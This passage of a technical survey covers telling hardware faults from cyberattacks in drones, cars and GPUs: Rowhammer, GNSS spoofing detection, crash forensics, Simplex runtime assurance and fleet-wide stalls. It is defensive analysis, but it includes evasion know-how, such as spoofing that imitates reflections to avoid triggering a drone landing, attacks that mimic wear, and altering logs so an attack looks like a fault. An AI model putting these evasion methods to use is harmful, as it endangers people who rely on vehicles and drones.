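A gigabyte contains about 67 million groups of 16 bytes. At the earlier rough estimate of six radiation upsets per gigabyte per hour at cruising altitude, a ten-hour flight would cause 60 flips per gigabyte. If nothing corrected them, we would expect one double flip in about 37,000 flights. The most vulnerable card in *GPUThor* had about 94,400 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, for which the formula predicts about 265 double flips, and the team counted 306. Frequent double flips therefore suggest a cause other than ordinary radiation, though a single particle can sometimes flip several neighbouring bits.

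A failing memory chip is harder to rule out, because it also produces errors repeatedly. After an uncorrectable error, the card retires the affected row and uses a spare one. At the ninth such error in one section of memory, the card reports that it is defective. Lin and colleagues could bring a card to this state within 18 hours. An operator who believes the report will replace the card, and the attacker's program can then attack the new one.

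OSG (2026), a research computing organisation, passed on advice from Nvidia that includes monitoring memory errors, unexpected resets and retired rows. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the researchers would treat a spike in corrected errors as an attack in progress. That is a sensible precaution, but a solar storm or a failing chip can also cause a spike. One way to check is to stop suspicious programs one at a time and see whether the errors stop, since radiation flips bits whichever program is running. The counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, however, and a triple bit flip that escapes detection doesn't cause the card to retire a row.

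An attacker using Rowhammer has to run a program on the machine's own graphics processor. A car that runs only its manufacturer's software offers fewer opportunities for this than a computer shared by several customers. The experiments also used workstation cards, not driving computers, and the attack flipped no bits on the cards the team tried that had newer or different types of memory.

### Reflected and forged satellite signals

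A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals. If a signal bounces off a building and travels 30 metres further than the direct route, it arrives 0.1 microseconds late. A receiver that relies on the delayed signal will place that satellite 30 metres too far away, which shifts the calculated position.

The receiver measures the travel time by shifting a stored copy of the satellite's code until it matches the incoming signal. A clean signal produces a symmetrical peak at the best match. A reflection adds a second, later peak that overlaps the first and distorts it. Spoofing can produce a similar distortion. In a carry-off attack, the spoofer first lines up a counterfeit with the genuine signal, then gradually shifts the counterfeit away so that the receiver follows it.

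The two differ in strength. A reflection is usually weaker than the direct signal, while a counterfeit has to be strong enough to take over the receiver. In simplified form, the signs are:

| Situation | Received power | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | Normal | Symmetrical |
| Reflections | Close to normal | Distorted |
| Carry-off spoofing | Raised | Distorted |
| Jamming | Strongly raised | Buried in noise |

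The detector in *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) sorts signals into these four classes. In more than 900,000 tests on over 25 sets of recorded data, it raised an alarm for every spoofing and jamming attack, with false alarms in fewer than 0.6% of tests on a single channel. It could usually distinguish even low-power spoofing from ordinary reflections. Later that year, *Maximum-Likelihood Power-Distortion Monitoring for GNSS Signal Authentication* (Gross, Kilic and Humphreys, 2017) improved how the detector measures distortion. The new version was less likely to mistake reflections for spoofing but needed more computation.

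A firmware update could add the original detector to many receivers. However, recorded attacks don't change in response to a defence, so a perfect score on them doesn't show that the detector would catch a spoofer who adjusts the signal's power to defeat it.

Low-cost satellite navigation receivers can distinguish spoofing from jamming. In a laboratory test in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025), signal quality fell by about 1 decibel for every decibel that jamming added to the received power. Spoofing also adds power, but signal quality stays higher than it would if jamming added the same power, because the receiver treats the counterfeit as a good signal.

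Movement also helps distinguish reflections from spoofing. Reflections change as a drone flies past a building, and they mostly affect signals from satellites in certain directions. A single spoofing transmitter usually imitates all the satellites at once, and its signals all come from the same direction.

### How likely is spoofing?

Even a sign that fits spoofing well may have a harmless cause if spoofing is rare. Suppose a drone's position jumps, and the power and the peak show a pattern typical of spoofing. All the rates in this example are invented:

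- Reflections cause a position jump once per 100 hours, and 5% of these jumps show the pattern.
- Spoofing causes a jump once per 10,000 hours, and 90% of these jumps show the pattern.

If these are the only two possible causes and never coincide, Bayes' rule gives the probability of spoofing:

P = (s × a) / (s × a + r × b)

Here s and r are the hourly rates of jumps from spoofing and from reflections, and a and b are the shares of those jumps that show the pattern. In a million hours, spoofing produces 100 jumps, of which 90 show the pattern, and reflections produce 10,000, of which 500 do. The probability that a jump with the pattern came from spoofing is therefore 90/590, or about 15%, although the pattern is 18 times as common in jumps from spoofing as in jumps from reflections.

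| Situation | Matching jumps from spoofing | Matching jumps from reflections | Probability of spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Spoofing 100 times as common | 9,000 | 500 | 95% |
| Attacker imitates reflections | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Both changes | 500 | 500 | 50% |

In the third row, the attacker imitates reflections so well that only 5% of spoofed jumps show the pattern, the same share as for reflections. The pattern then doesn't help distinguish the two causes, and the result depends only on how common each one is. In the fourth row they are equally common, so the drone can do no better than chance.

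The same reading can thus call for a different diagnosis near a war zone than over a quiet suburb. The drone needs an estimate of how common spoofing is in the area, which is the least reliable number in the calculation.

The drone can act before it is certain. Suppose an early landing costs $100 and following a false position costs $5,000 on average (these figures are also invented). Landing is cheaper whenever the probability of spoofing exceeds 2% (100 / 5,000). The drone should land even at 15%, where reflections are still the more likely explanation. At 1% it should fly on, so an attacker who imitates reflections well enough could spoof the drone without triggering a landing.

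### Methods for separating faults from attacks

Roy and Dey use a model of the machine to estimate any push that the model can't explain. They then check whether the push has the direction of a known fault or of a false command to the actuators. Their simulated machine has two states, such as two speeds. A fault pushes these in the ratio 2 to 5, and a false command pushes them in the ratio 3 to 2. On a graph, each ratio is a line through zero, and the software calculates:

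M = distance from the attack line − distance from the fault line

The software diagnoses a fault if M is positive, meaning the push is closer to the fault line, and an attack if M is negative. For example, an estimated push of (2.5, 3.5) is about 1.5 from the attack line and 1.0 from the fault line, so M is about 0.5 and the software diagnoses a fault.

Roy and Dey tested this method on one simulated fault and one simulated attack. It identified both correctly, although it took 0.2 seconds to classify the fault. Two cases are too few to estimate an accuracy rate. The method also assumes that engineers know each fault's direction in advance, that the sensors are reliable, and that a fault and an attack never happen together.

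Nobody can tell a fault from an attack by a machine's movement alone if both push it in the same direction. A worn motor that delivers 20% less thrust affects a drone just as a false command for 20% less thrust does. Roy and Dey call such attacks fault-mimicking. The drone could compare the command its controller sent with the one the motor received, but an attacker who controls the motor's electronics could also falsify the record of what the motor received.

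Banks of models, like the estimators described earlier that each ignore a different sensor, can also help locate an attack. *Distributed Unknown-Input-Observers for Cyber Attack Detection and Isolation in Formation Flying UAVs* (2017) uses such a bank to identify a compromised drone in a simulated formation and remove it safely. This shows which drone is behaving wrongly, but a broken sensor could make a drone send equally wrong data. The rest of the formation has to stop relying on that drone either way, but the owner needs to know the cause to decide whether to replace a sensor or search all the drones for malware.

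The timing and location of errors provide further evidence for telling faults from attacks. Wear often causes small errors before a part fails, while an attack can start at full strength. However, an attacker can imitate wear by increasing a bias slowly. If two gyroscopes go wrong in the same second, the errors probably have a shared cause, which could be an attacker's loudspeaker or a loose motor that shakes them both.

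Some faults have physical side effects that an attacker may not reproduce. Roy and Dey cite research on power grids, where protective switches disconnect a line after a short circuit. An attacker can trip these switches without the surge of current that a real short circuit causes. Similarly, a robot could check for a rise in motor current whenever a sensor indicates a jammed joint.

On a car's internal network, the hardware fingerprints described earlier can show whether a strange message came from the unit it appears to come from. Clock speed is one such fingerprint. If one unit's clock runs 100 parts per million faster than another's, its regular messages gain a millisecond every ten seconds. If the fingerprint matches, the unit is either faulty or controlled by an attacker. Bulusu describes how attackers learned to imitate another unit's clock and researchers then turned to voltage patterns,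 which are harder to copy using software alone.

Learned classifiers can combine many such clues. Researchers have trained them to separate faults from attacks in systems such as power grids and smart buildings. However, if attacks are rare, most of the attack warnings will be false, as with the alarms for unfamiliar scenes. If a classifier is right 95% of the time for both faults and attacks, but faults are 100 times as common, only 16% of its attack warnings will be correct. It may do even worse on kinds of attack missing from its training data.

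Detecting replayed sensor data takes active challenges like those described earlier, as *QUADFormer* (2024), a study of attacks on four-propeller drones, points out. Such challenges can also help to separate attacks from faults. For a radar that skips pulses at random, the results might mean:

| Echoes during the pause | Echoes after the pause | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The sensor works and the echoes are real |
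| Yes | Yes | An outside signal, or electronics that keep repeating old data |
| No | No | A broken sensor, or nothing within range |

An outside signal may come from another car's radar rather than an attacker. An attacker who detects the sensor's pause quickly enough can also stop transmitting, which would make the false echoes look real. In Bulusu's comparison of defences, PyCRA, a system that challenges sensors, can detect an attack but doesn't correct for it.

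### Investigating a crash

After a crash, investigators have more time to identify the cause than the machine had, but they may have less evidence. DFRWS's *Built To Fall* (2026), a digital forensics workshop notice, discusses five years of drone incidents that disrupted public infrastructure. Many were hard to classify as benign, accidental or malicious because evidence was lacking or nobody caught a suspect.

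Ordinary drone logs record positions, speeds and commands but not which parts of the program were running. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents MAYDAY, the crash-tracing tool mentioned earlier, which adds the missing information to ArduPilot's log. After a crash, MAYDAY looks for the controller that went wrong first, such as the one for forward speed, and identifies which of its variables were probably corrupted. It then traces those variables back through the program's log to the code that may contain the bug.

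In one of the simulated crashes, a drone picked up a package, and the operator increased a control setting to make up for the weight. The drone flew straight without trouble, then became unstable after a 90-degree turn and crashed. MAYDAY traced the crash to the new setting, which the program had accepted without checking whether it was within a safe range. This happened more than 9,000 control cycles before the drone's speed began to go wrong, so an investigator who looked only at the final minutes could easily have blamed the turn.

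Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on ten such crashes, all based on real bugs in ArduPilot. Each time, it narrowed the search to between 22 and 137 lines of code that included the bug. A simpler method that used only the ordinary log and the source code left thousands of blocks of code to check. MAYDAY's extra logging used an average of 3.3% of the time available for each task and produced up to 1.3 gigabytes in a 30-minute flight, which an ordinary memory card can hold.

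Finding the bug doesn't show whether anyone exploited it. Kim and colleagues point out that all ten crashes could have been accidents or attacks, since an operator can mistakenly enter the same dangerous value that an attacker would send on purpose. Comparing the drone's log with the ground station's can expose a command that came from somewhere else, but not one that a malicious employee sent from the ground station.

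MAYDAY is also the wrong tool for spoofed sensors, because the weakness is then in the sensor, not the control program. Investigators have to look for contradictions between sensors instead. They can also replay the flight in a simulator after changing one factor, for example by restoring the old setting or reducing the wind, and see whether the drone still crashes. This shows which factors were necessary for the crash but not who was responsible for them. All these methods depend on intact logs, and an attacker who can alter the logs can make an attack look like a fault.

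If a drone disappears, investigators have only the data it transmitted. *FIRA*, by Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, addresses this problem for drones whose neural networks keep learning in flight. An attacker can poison this learning by placing misleading objects in front of the camera, and the copy of the network stored at the ground station won't include the resulting changes. FIRA therefore transmits the most informative parts of the updated network along with other flight data. After a crash, it reconstructs the network and the sequence of events that led to the crash.

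FIRA correctly attributed 46 of 48 simulated crashes (95.8%) to the network. In one of the two failures, it did not detect the poisoning at a data rate of 0.2 megabits per second, although it did in the same scenario at 0.1 and 0.3. Huang and colleagues explain that the additional data at 0.2 came mostly from healthy parts of the network, which masked the poisoned ones.

A poisoned network caused all 48 crashes, so a tool that always named the network as the cause would have scored 100%. Researchers would have to test FIRA on crashes with other causes, such as strong wind or an empty battery, to find out how often it names a healthy network as the cause.

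## Defences that work whatever the cause, and how they conflict

Some defences respond to a danger without diagnosing its cause, because diagnosis can take months and a car that is about to hit something may have only a second or two. A car that is too close to an obstacle has to brake, whether the cause is a bug, an attack or an unfamiliar scene.

### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, mentioned earlier, began as a way to test new controllers safely on equipment that could do harm, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

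- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe
- a simple, verified controller that keeps the machine out of danger, for example by braking
- a monitor that decides which controller is in charge

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that machines with learned parts need it because testing and verification can't rule out situations their developers didn't anticipate. Testing and verification still help by supplying the monitor's thresholds and safety rules.

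The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the last safe moment depends on the stopping distance, d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 4.5 + 18.75, or about 23 metres, to stop. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 4.5 + 37.5 = 42 metres.

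A monitor that wrongly assumes a dry road still switches at 23 metres. After the delay, 18.75 metres remain. Braking over that distance leaves v² = 15² − 2 × 3 × 18.75 = 112.5, so the car hits the obstacle at 10.6 metres per second. A sensor that overstates the distance by 10 metres does about as much harm on a dry road:

| Situation | True distance at the switch | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
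| Dry road, correct data | 23 m | 23 m | Stops just in time |
| Wet road, correct data | 42 m | 42 m | Stops just in time |
| Wet road, monitor assumes a dry one | 23 m | 42 m | Hits at 10.6 m/s |
| Dry road, sensor reads 10 m too far | 13 m | 23 m | Hits at 11.0 m/s |

The sensor error does the same damage whether a fault or an attacker caused it. A separate sensor of a different type would help the monitor in the last case but not in the third, where the distance is correct but the assumption about the road is wrong.

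The designer could set the monitor for a wet road at all times. On a dry road, the car would then start braking 19 metres, or 1.25 seconds, earlier than necessary for a stationary object, even if the complex controller was about to steer around it. Engineers have to design the switch for each machine because no single rule suits them all.

They also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), this happens once the system is safe and stable. If the car switched back at the same distance at which it had switched away, the two controllers might alternate several times a second, so it is sensible to require a larger distance before switching back.

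An intruder in the complex controller must not be able to change the monitor. BlueBox, a version of Simplex that Bulusu describes, runs the two controllers on isolated hardware and vetoes commands that would flip a drone or take it outside its permitted area. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) describes another version that also watches side channels, which are physical traces of how the complex controller is running, to detect some intrusions sooner.

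The US Air Force has used a related system on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls it up. It has saved more than ten pilots. Because it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, an error in the aircraft's measured position could make it fail.

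Recent work extends runtime assurance beyond steering and braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies it to perception, where learned and safety components can exchange information. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier systems protect a vehicle only from immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework also checks whether the vehicle could still finish its mission after carrying out a command, for instance without entering a restricted area or exceeding its remaining budget.

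### Restarts that remove intruders

Planned restarts that clear memory leaks can also remove an intruder's changes. *Software Rejuvenation for Safe Operation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues) describes periodically restoring a controller from a clean saved image. *YOLO* ("You Only Live Once"; Arroyo, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2019) describes restarting the controller as often as the machine can tolerate.

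Restarting the software works because a moving machine has inertia. An engine keeps turning and a drone keeps flying during the restart, and the software then recovers most of its lost state from the sensors. YOLO also rearranges the program at each restart, so an attack that worked before may not work again.

In tests on real equipment, a car's engine controller tolerated a restart every 125 milliseconds, and a four-propeller drone tolerated one every second. *FIRED* (2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that restoring the drone's program took about 3 milliseconds. Twenty students watched videos of the drone hovering and began to notice oscillations when the restart interval was between half a second and one second. The flight data also showed little effect at longer intervals and a sharp rise in unsteadiness at shorter ones.

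Arroyo and colleagues compare these intervals with the time an attack takes. In an older experiment on a 1.8-gigahertz computer, the fastest attack that had to search for the program's layout took 29 seconds. On a 200-megahertz controller, it might take nine times as long, or more than four minutes, so a restart every second would interrupt it long before it could succeed.

Some attacks take effect at once, however. The intruder has up to a second of control, enough time for a drone flying at 10 metres per second to cover 10 metres. Restarts also don't help against a spoofed sensor, because the restarted program receives the same false signal. Arroyo and colleagues exclude sensor attacks and attacks that aim only to stop the machine.

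Restarting a drone less often keeps it steadier in wind but gives an intruder more time. *FIRED* tested a drone in wind from fans and found that it rolled noticeably with a restart every second but was much steadier with one every eight seconds. A drone that adapts its restarts to the wind therefore gives an intruder up to eight times as long on a gusty day.

Larger computers restart too slowly for this method. In *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Li, Wang and Zhang measured restart times on Jackal, a wheeled robot. Restarting the whole system took 87.3 seconds, and restarting only the control program took 3.56 seconds, but the robot strayed more than 0.4 metres from its path if interrupted for longer than about 0.2 seconds.

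### A backup that receives its inputs late

BFT++, named after Byzantine fault tolerance, protects a backup controller by delaying its inputs. Bulusu and Al Maruf and colleagues describe slightly different versions. Combined, they work like this:

1. The main controllers process each input at once, while the backup receives it through a queue, for example three control cycles later.
2. An attacker sends an input that exploits a flaw. The main controllers have different code or memory layouts, so an attack designed for one of them crashes another.
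3. The crash reveals the attack before the harmful input reaches the backup.
4. The system deletes that input from the queue and restores the main controllers from the backup.

The queue has to be longer than the time an attack takes to cause a crash. Al Maruf and colleagues report a worst case of two cycles until the crash and two more for restoration. A machine therefore stays safe if it can survive four disrupted cycles, or 40 milliseconds for a drone with a 10-millisecond cycle.

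In the simple control loop used earlier, with A = 1.2 and no correction, a deviation of 10 centimetres grows to 10 × 1.2⁴, or about 21 centimetres, over four cycles. Normal control would then quickly reduce it. An attacker who sends harmful commands during the first two cycles can cause a larger deviation, so designers have to base their calculations on the worst commands the motors can carry out.

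BFT++ would probably not have saved Ariane 5, although a number that was too large crashed both of its units. Deleting one reading helps only if the next one is harmless, and the rocket's horizontal speed kept rising, so the next reading would probably have been too large as well. The method also misses inputs that cause a wrong answer without a crash, such as a plausible but false lidar distance.

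### Degraded modes and safe stops

When a machine can't restore normal operation, it can continue with fewer abilities. A car with a failed long-range sensor can drive more slowly, and a drone that loses contact with its ground station can land. Li and colleagues count 11 such fail-safe modes in the drone software ArduPilot. If no available mode is safe enough, the machine has to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

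A stopped machine is not always in a stable state. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic and unplanned road closures after a fireworks display trapped Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco. *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应* (箫雨, 2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, states that some ran out of battery while waiting and needed towing. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) adds that the cars blocked traffic. A fallback that involves waiting therefore needs a limit on how long the machine can wait.

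### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut seven months earlier had shown that stopping can be safe for one car but cause trouble when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee and wait for a reply before proceeding.

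Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the first traffic lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, though Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as congestion. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most crossings did not lead to a long stop.

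The remaining stops could block roads and delay emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm. Waymo had suspended its service by then, but cars that were already stuck still blocked the road. The agency says it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

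A remote service that normally copes can suddenly fall behind, as a simple model shows. Suppose 800 cars rely on 40 employees, who each need one minute to answer a request (these numbers are invented, since Waymo has not disclosed its staffing). The employees can release 40 cars a minute. If each car then drives for six minutes before its next request, only 40 × 6 = 240 cars are moving at any time. The other 560 are stopped, and each waits 560/40 = 14 minutes for an answer.

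| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 787 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | 762 | 38 | 1 minute |
| 12 minutes | 480 | 320 | 8 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 240 | 560 | 14 minutes |

The model assumes that requests arrive evenly. In the second row, the staff are almost fully occupied but there is still no queue. If requests become somewhat more frequent, hundreds of cars stop. The power cut is a common cause, like a shared power supply in a computer, because it makes all the cars need the same help at the same time.

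Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which lets cars cross dark junctions with fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet or when it would expand its capacity.

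Fewer checks mean shorter queues but fewer chances for a person to correct a car's mistake. How much this reduces safety depends on how often remote staff used to overrule the cars, which Waymo's account does not include. The alert avoids this trade-off because it lets the company suspend service before the queue grows.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff handle each car separately.

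Another fleet stopped on 31 March 2026, when about 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan. Some stood on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police blamed a "system failure", but the cause was still under investigation the next day (Reuters, 2026). Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that China then suspended new robotaxi licences. To avoid trapping passengers in this way, a fleet needs a way to move stopped cars even when their normal control system is unavailable.

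San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. A company could also limit how many cars may wait in one area and send new trips elsewhere before the area reaches that limit.

### How defences get in each other's way

If a defence responds to attacks by stopping the machine, an attacker can stop the machine by triggering the defence. Many security tools end a program when they detect an intrusion, so an attacker who can't take control of the program can still crash it after every restart. Rearranging the program, as YOLO does, may prevent the takeover but not the crash. False lidar points can likewise make a Simplex monitor brake for an obstacle that isn't there.

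Li and colleagues built Gecko to keep a machine running during repeated attacks. It divides the program into compartments, identifies the one that received the harmful input, and replaces it with a simpler version. It then restores clean data, which avoids a sensor recalibration that could take several seconds. In tests on a simulated drone, a simulated Jackal and a real robot arm, tasks met 83.3% of their deadlines during recovery. In normal operation, Gecko slowed the programs by 8.28% on average. However, it relies on another tool to detect the attack, and an attacker can still choose which feature the machine loses.

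Restarts can interfere with braking. *FIRED* calculates that a brake controller that works for 125 milliseconds and then restarts for 20 would lose 20/145, or 13.8%, of its average braking. If it worked for one second and took 100 milliseconds to restart, it would lose about 9%. These figures were not measured in road tests, and they assume the car does not brake during a restart.

A 13.8% loss would reduce the braking in the Simplex example from 6 to about 5.2 metres per second squared and lengthen the stopping distance from 23 to 26 metres. If the monitor's designer didn't know about the restarts, the car would hit the obstacle at about 5.6 metres per second, even though both defences worked as designed.

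Frequent restarts can also destroy evidence. *FIRED* restarts the controller before an intruder can finish writing to the controller's permanent memory, but this also prevents the controller from saving a flight log there. Investigators need that log to use tools such as MAYDAY, so it would have to be kept on a separate device that lets the controller add entries but not change old ones.

Authentication takes time, which can make a task miss its deadline. In the earlier example of a drone with three tasks on one processor, tilt control ran for 2 milliseconds in every 10, and the three tasks together used 65% of the processor. If checking message codes adds 2 milliseconds to each run of tilt control, the total rises to 85%, and deadlines are guaranteed only up to 78%.

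An exact calculation shows that the drone would still meet its deadlines. In the worst case, obstacle detection needs 20 milliseconds itself and waits 24 milliseconds for six runs of tilt control and 15 milliseconds for three position estimates, so it finishes after 59 milliseconds instead of 38. If the check took 4 milliseconds, the tasks would need 105% of the processor, and the drone would miss deadlines.

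Whether a defence's extra running time causes problems depends on how much spare time the machine has. In *FIRED*, rearranging the program made the engine controller's code take 2.13 times as long to run, with no observable effect on the engine. A controller with less spare time might have failed.

Identical backups share vulnerabilities as well as bugs, so one attack can work on all of them. *GURU* (2026) describes different designs as the established defence against shared software faults in the digital controls of nuclear plants.

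Different designs have a cost too. Assume that each version of a program has a 10% chance of containing a flaw an attacker can use, independently of the others:

| Arrangement | Attacker can control a majority | Attacker can disrupt at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical copies | 10% | 10% |
| Three different versions | 2.8% | 27.1% |

Using different versions of the controller makes a hijacking less likely, but it makes a forced stop more likely if the machine stops whenever the controllers disagree. That trade-off is usually acceptable for a warehouse robot, but a drone needs a voter that lets it keep flying when one version fails.

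Adversarial training, which adds altered images to a network's training data, can lower accuracy on ordinary images. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures mentioned earlier:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only when attackers alter more than about 16% of the pictures, the share q at which the accuracy lost on ordinary pictures, 7.9(1 − q), equals the accuracy gained on altered ones, 42.3q. Errors on the road are not equally serious, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous moment. Even so, a network trained this way may still be a poor choice for a car that seldom meets an attack and sees thousands of ordinary pedestrians, unless its other sensors make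 up for the lost accuracy.

Later training can also undo the protection. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a network's measured robustness may not hold once new data change its parameters. A company that retrains its cars to recognise floods would therefore have to test them on altered images again.

### What each defence covers

The ratings below are inferred from how the defences work, assuming that the Simplex monitor has its own processor but shares its sensors with the complex controller.

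| Perturbation | Identical backup | Simplex monitor | Frequent restarts | Delayed backup (BFT++) | Degraded mode or safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed computer | Covers: the spare takes over | In part: the monitor's own computer can fail | In part: clears flipped bits, not broken chips | In part: a wrong answer may not cause a crash | In part: needs a working computer to carry it out |
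| Software bug | Misses: has the same bug | In part: covers only the complex controller | In part: clears leaks, but the bug remains | In part: needs a crash and a harmless next input | In part: software must detect the problem |
| Late commands from overload | Misses: has the same workload | In part: stays on time but may get old data | In part: frees stuck programs, not capacity | Misses: nothing crashes | In part: lower speed allows more time |
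| False sensor signal | Misses: receives the same signal | Misses: relies on the same signal | Misses: the signal continues | Misses: the input looks valid | In part: an attacker may want the stop |
| Intruder in the main controller | Misses: has the same vulnerability | Covers: blocks dangerous commands | In part: limits the time in control | In part: the attack must cause a crash | In part: an attacker can provoke it |
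| Altered sign or unfamiliar scene | Misses: the same network makes the same error | In part: avoids obstacles but can't read signs | Misses: the scene stays the same | Misses: nothing crashes | In part: software must recognise its uncertainty |
| Operator's wrong command | Misses: carries out the same command | In part: blocks only commands that break a safety rule | Misses: the operator can repeat it | Misses: the command is valid | In part: the command may not look wrong |
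| Event affecting a whole fleet | Misses: every car has the same problem | In part: prevents collisions, not traffic jams | Misses: the event continues | Misses: nothing crashes | In part: protects each car but can block roads |
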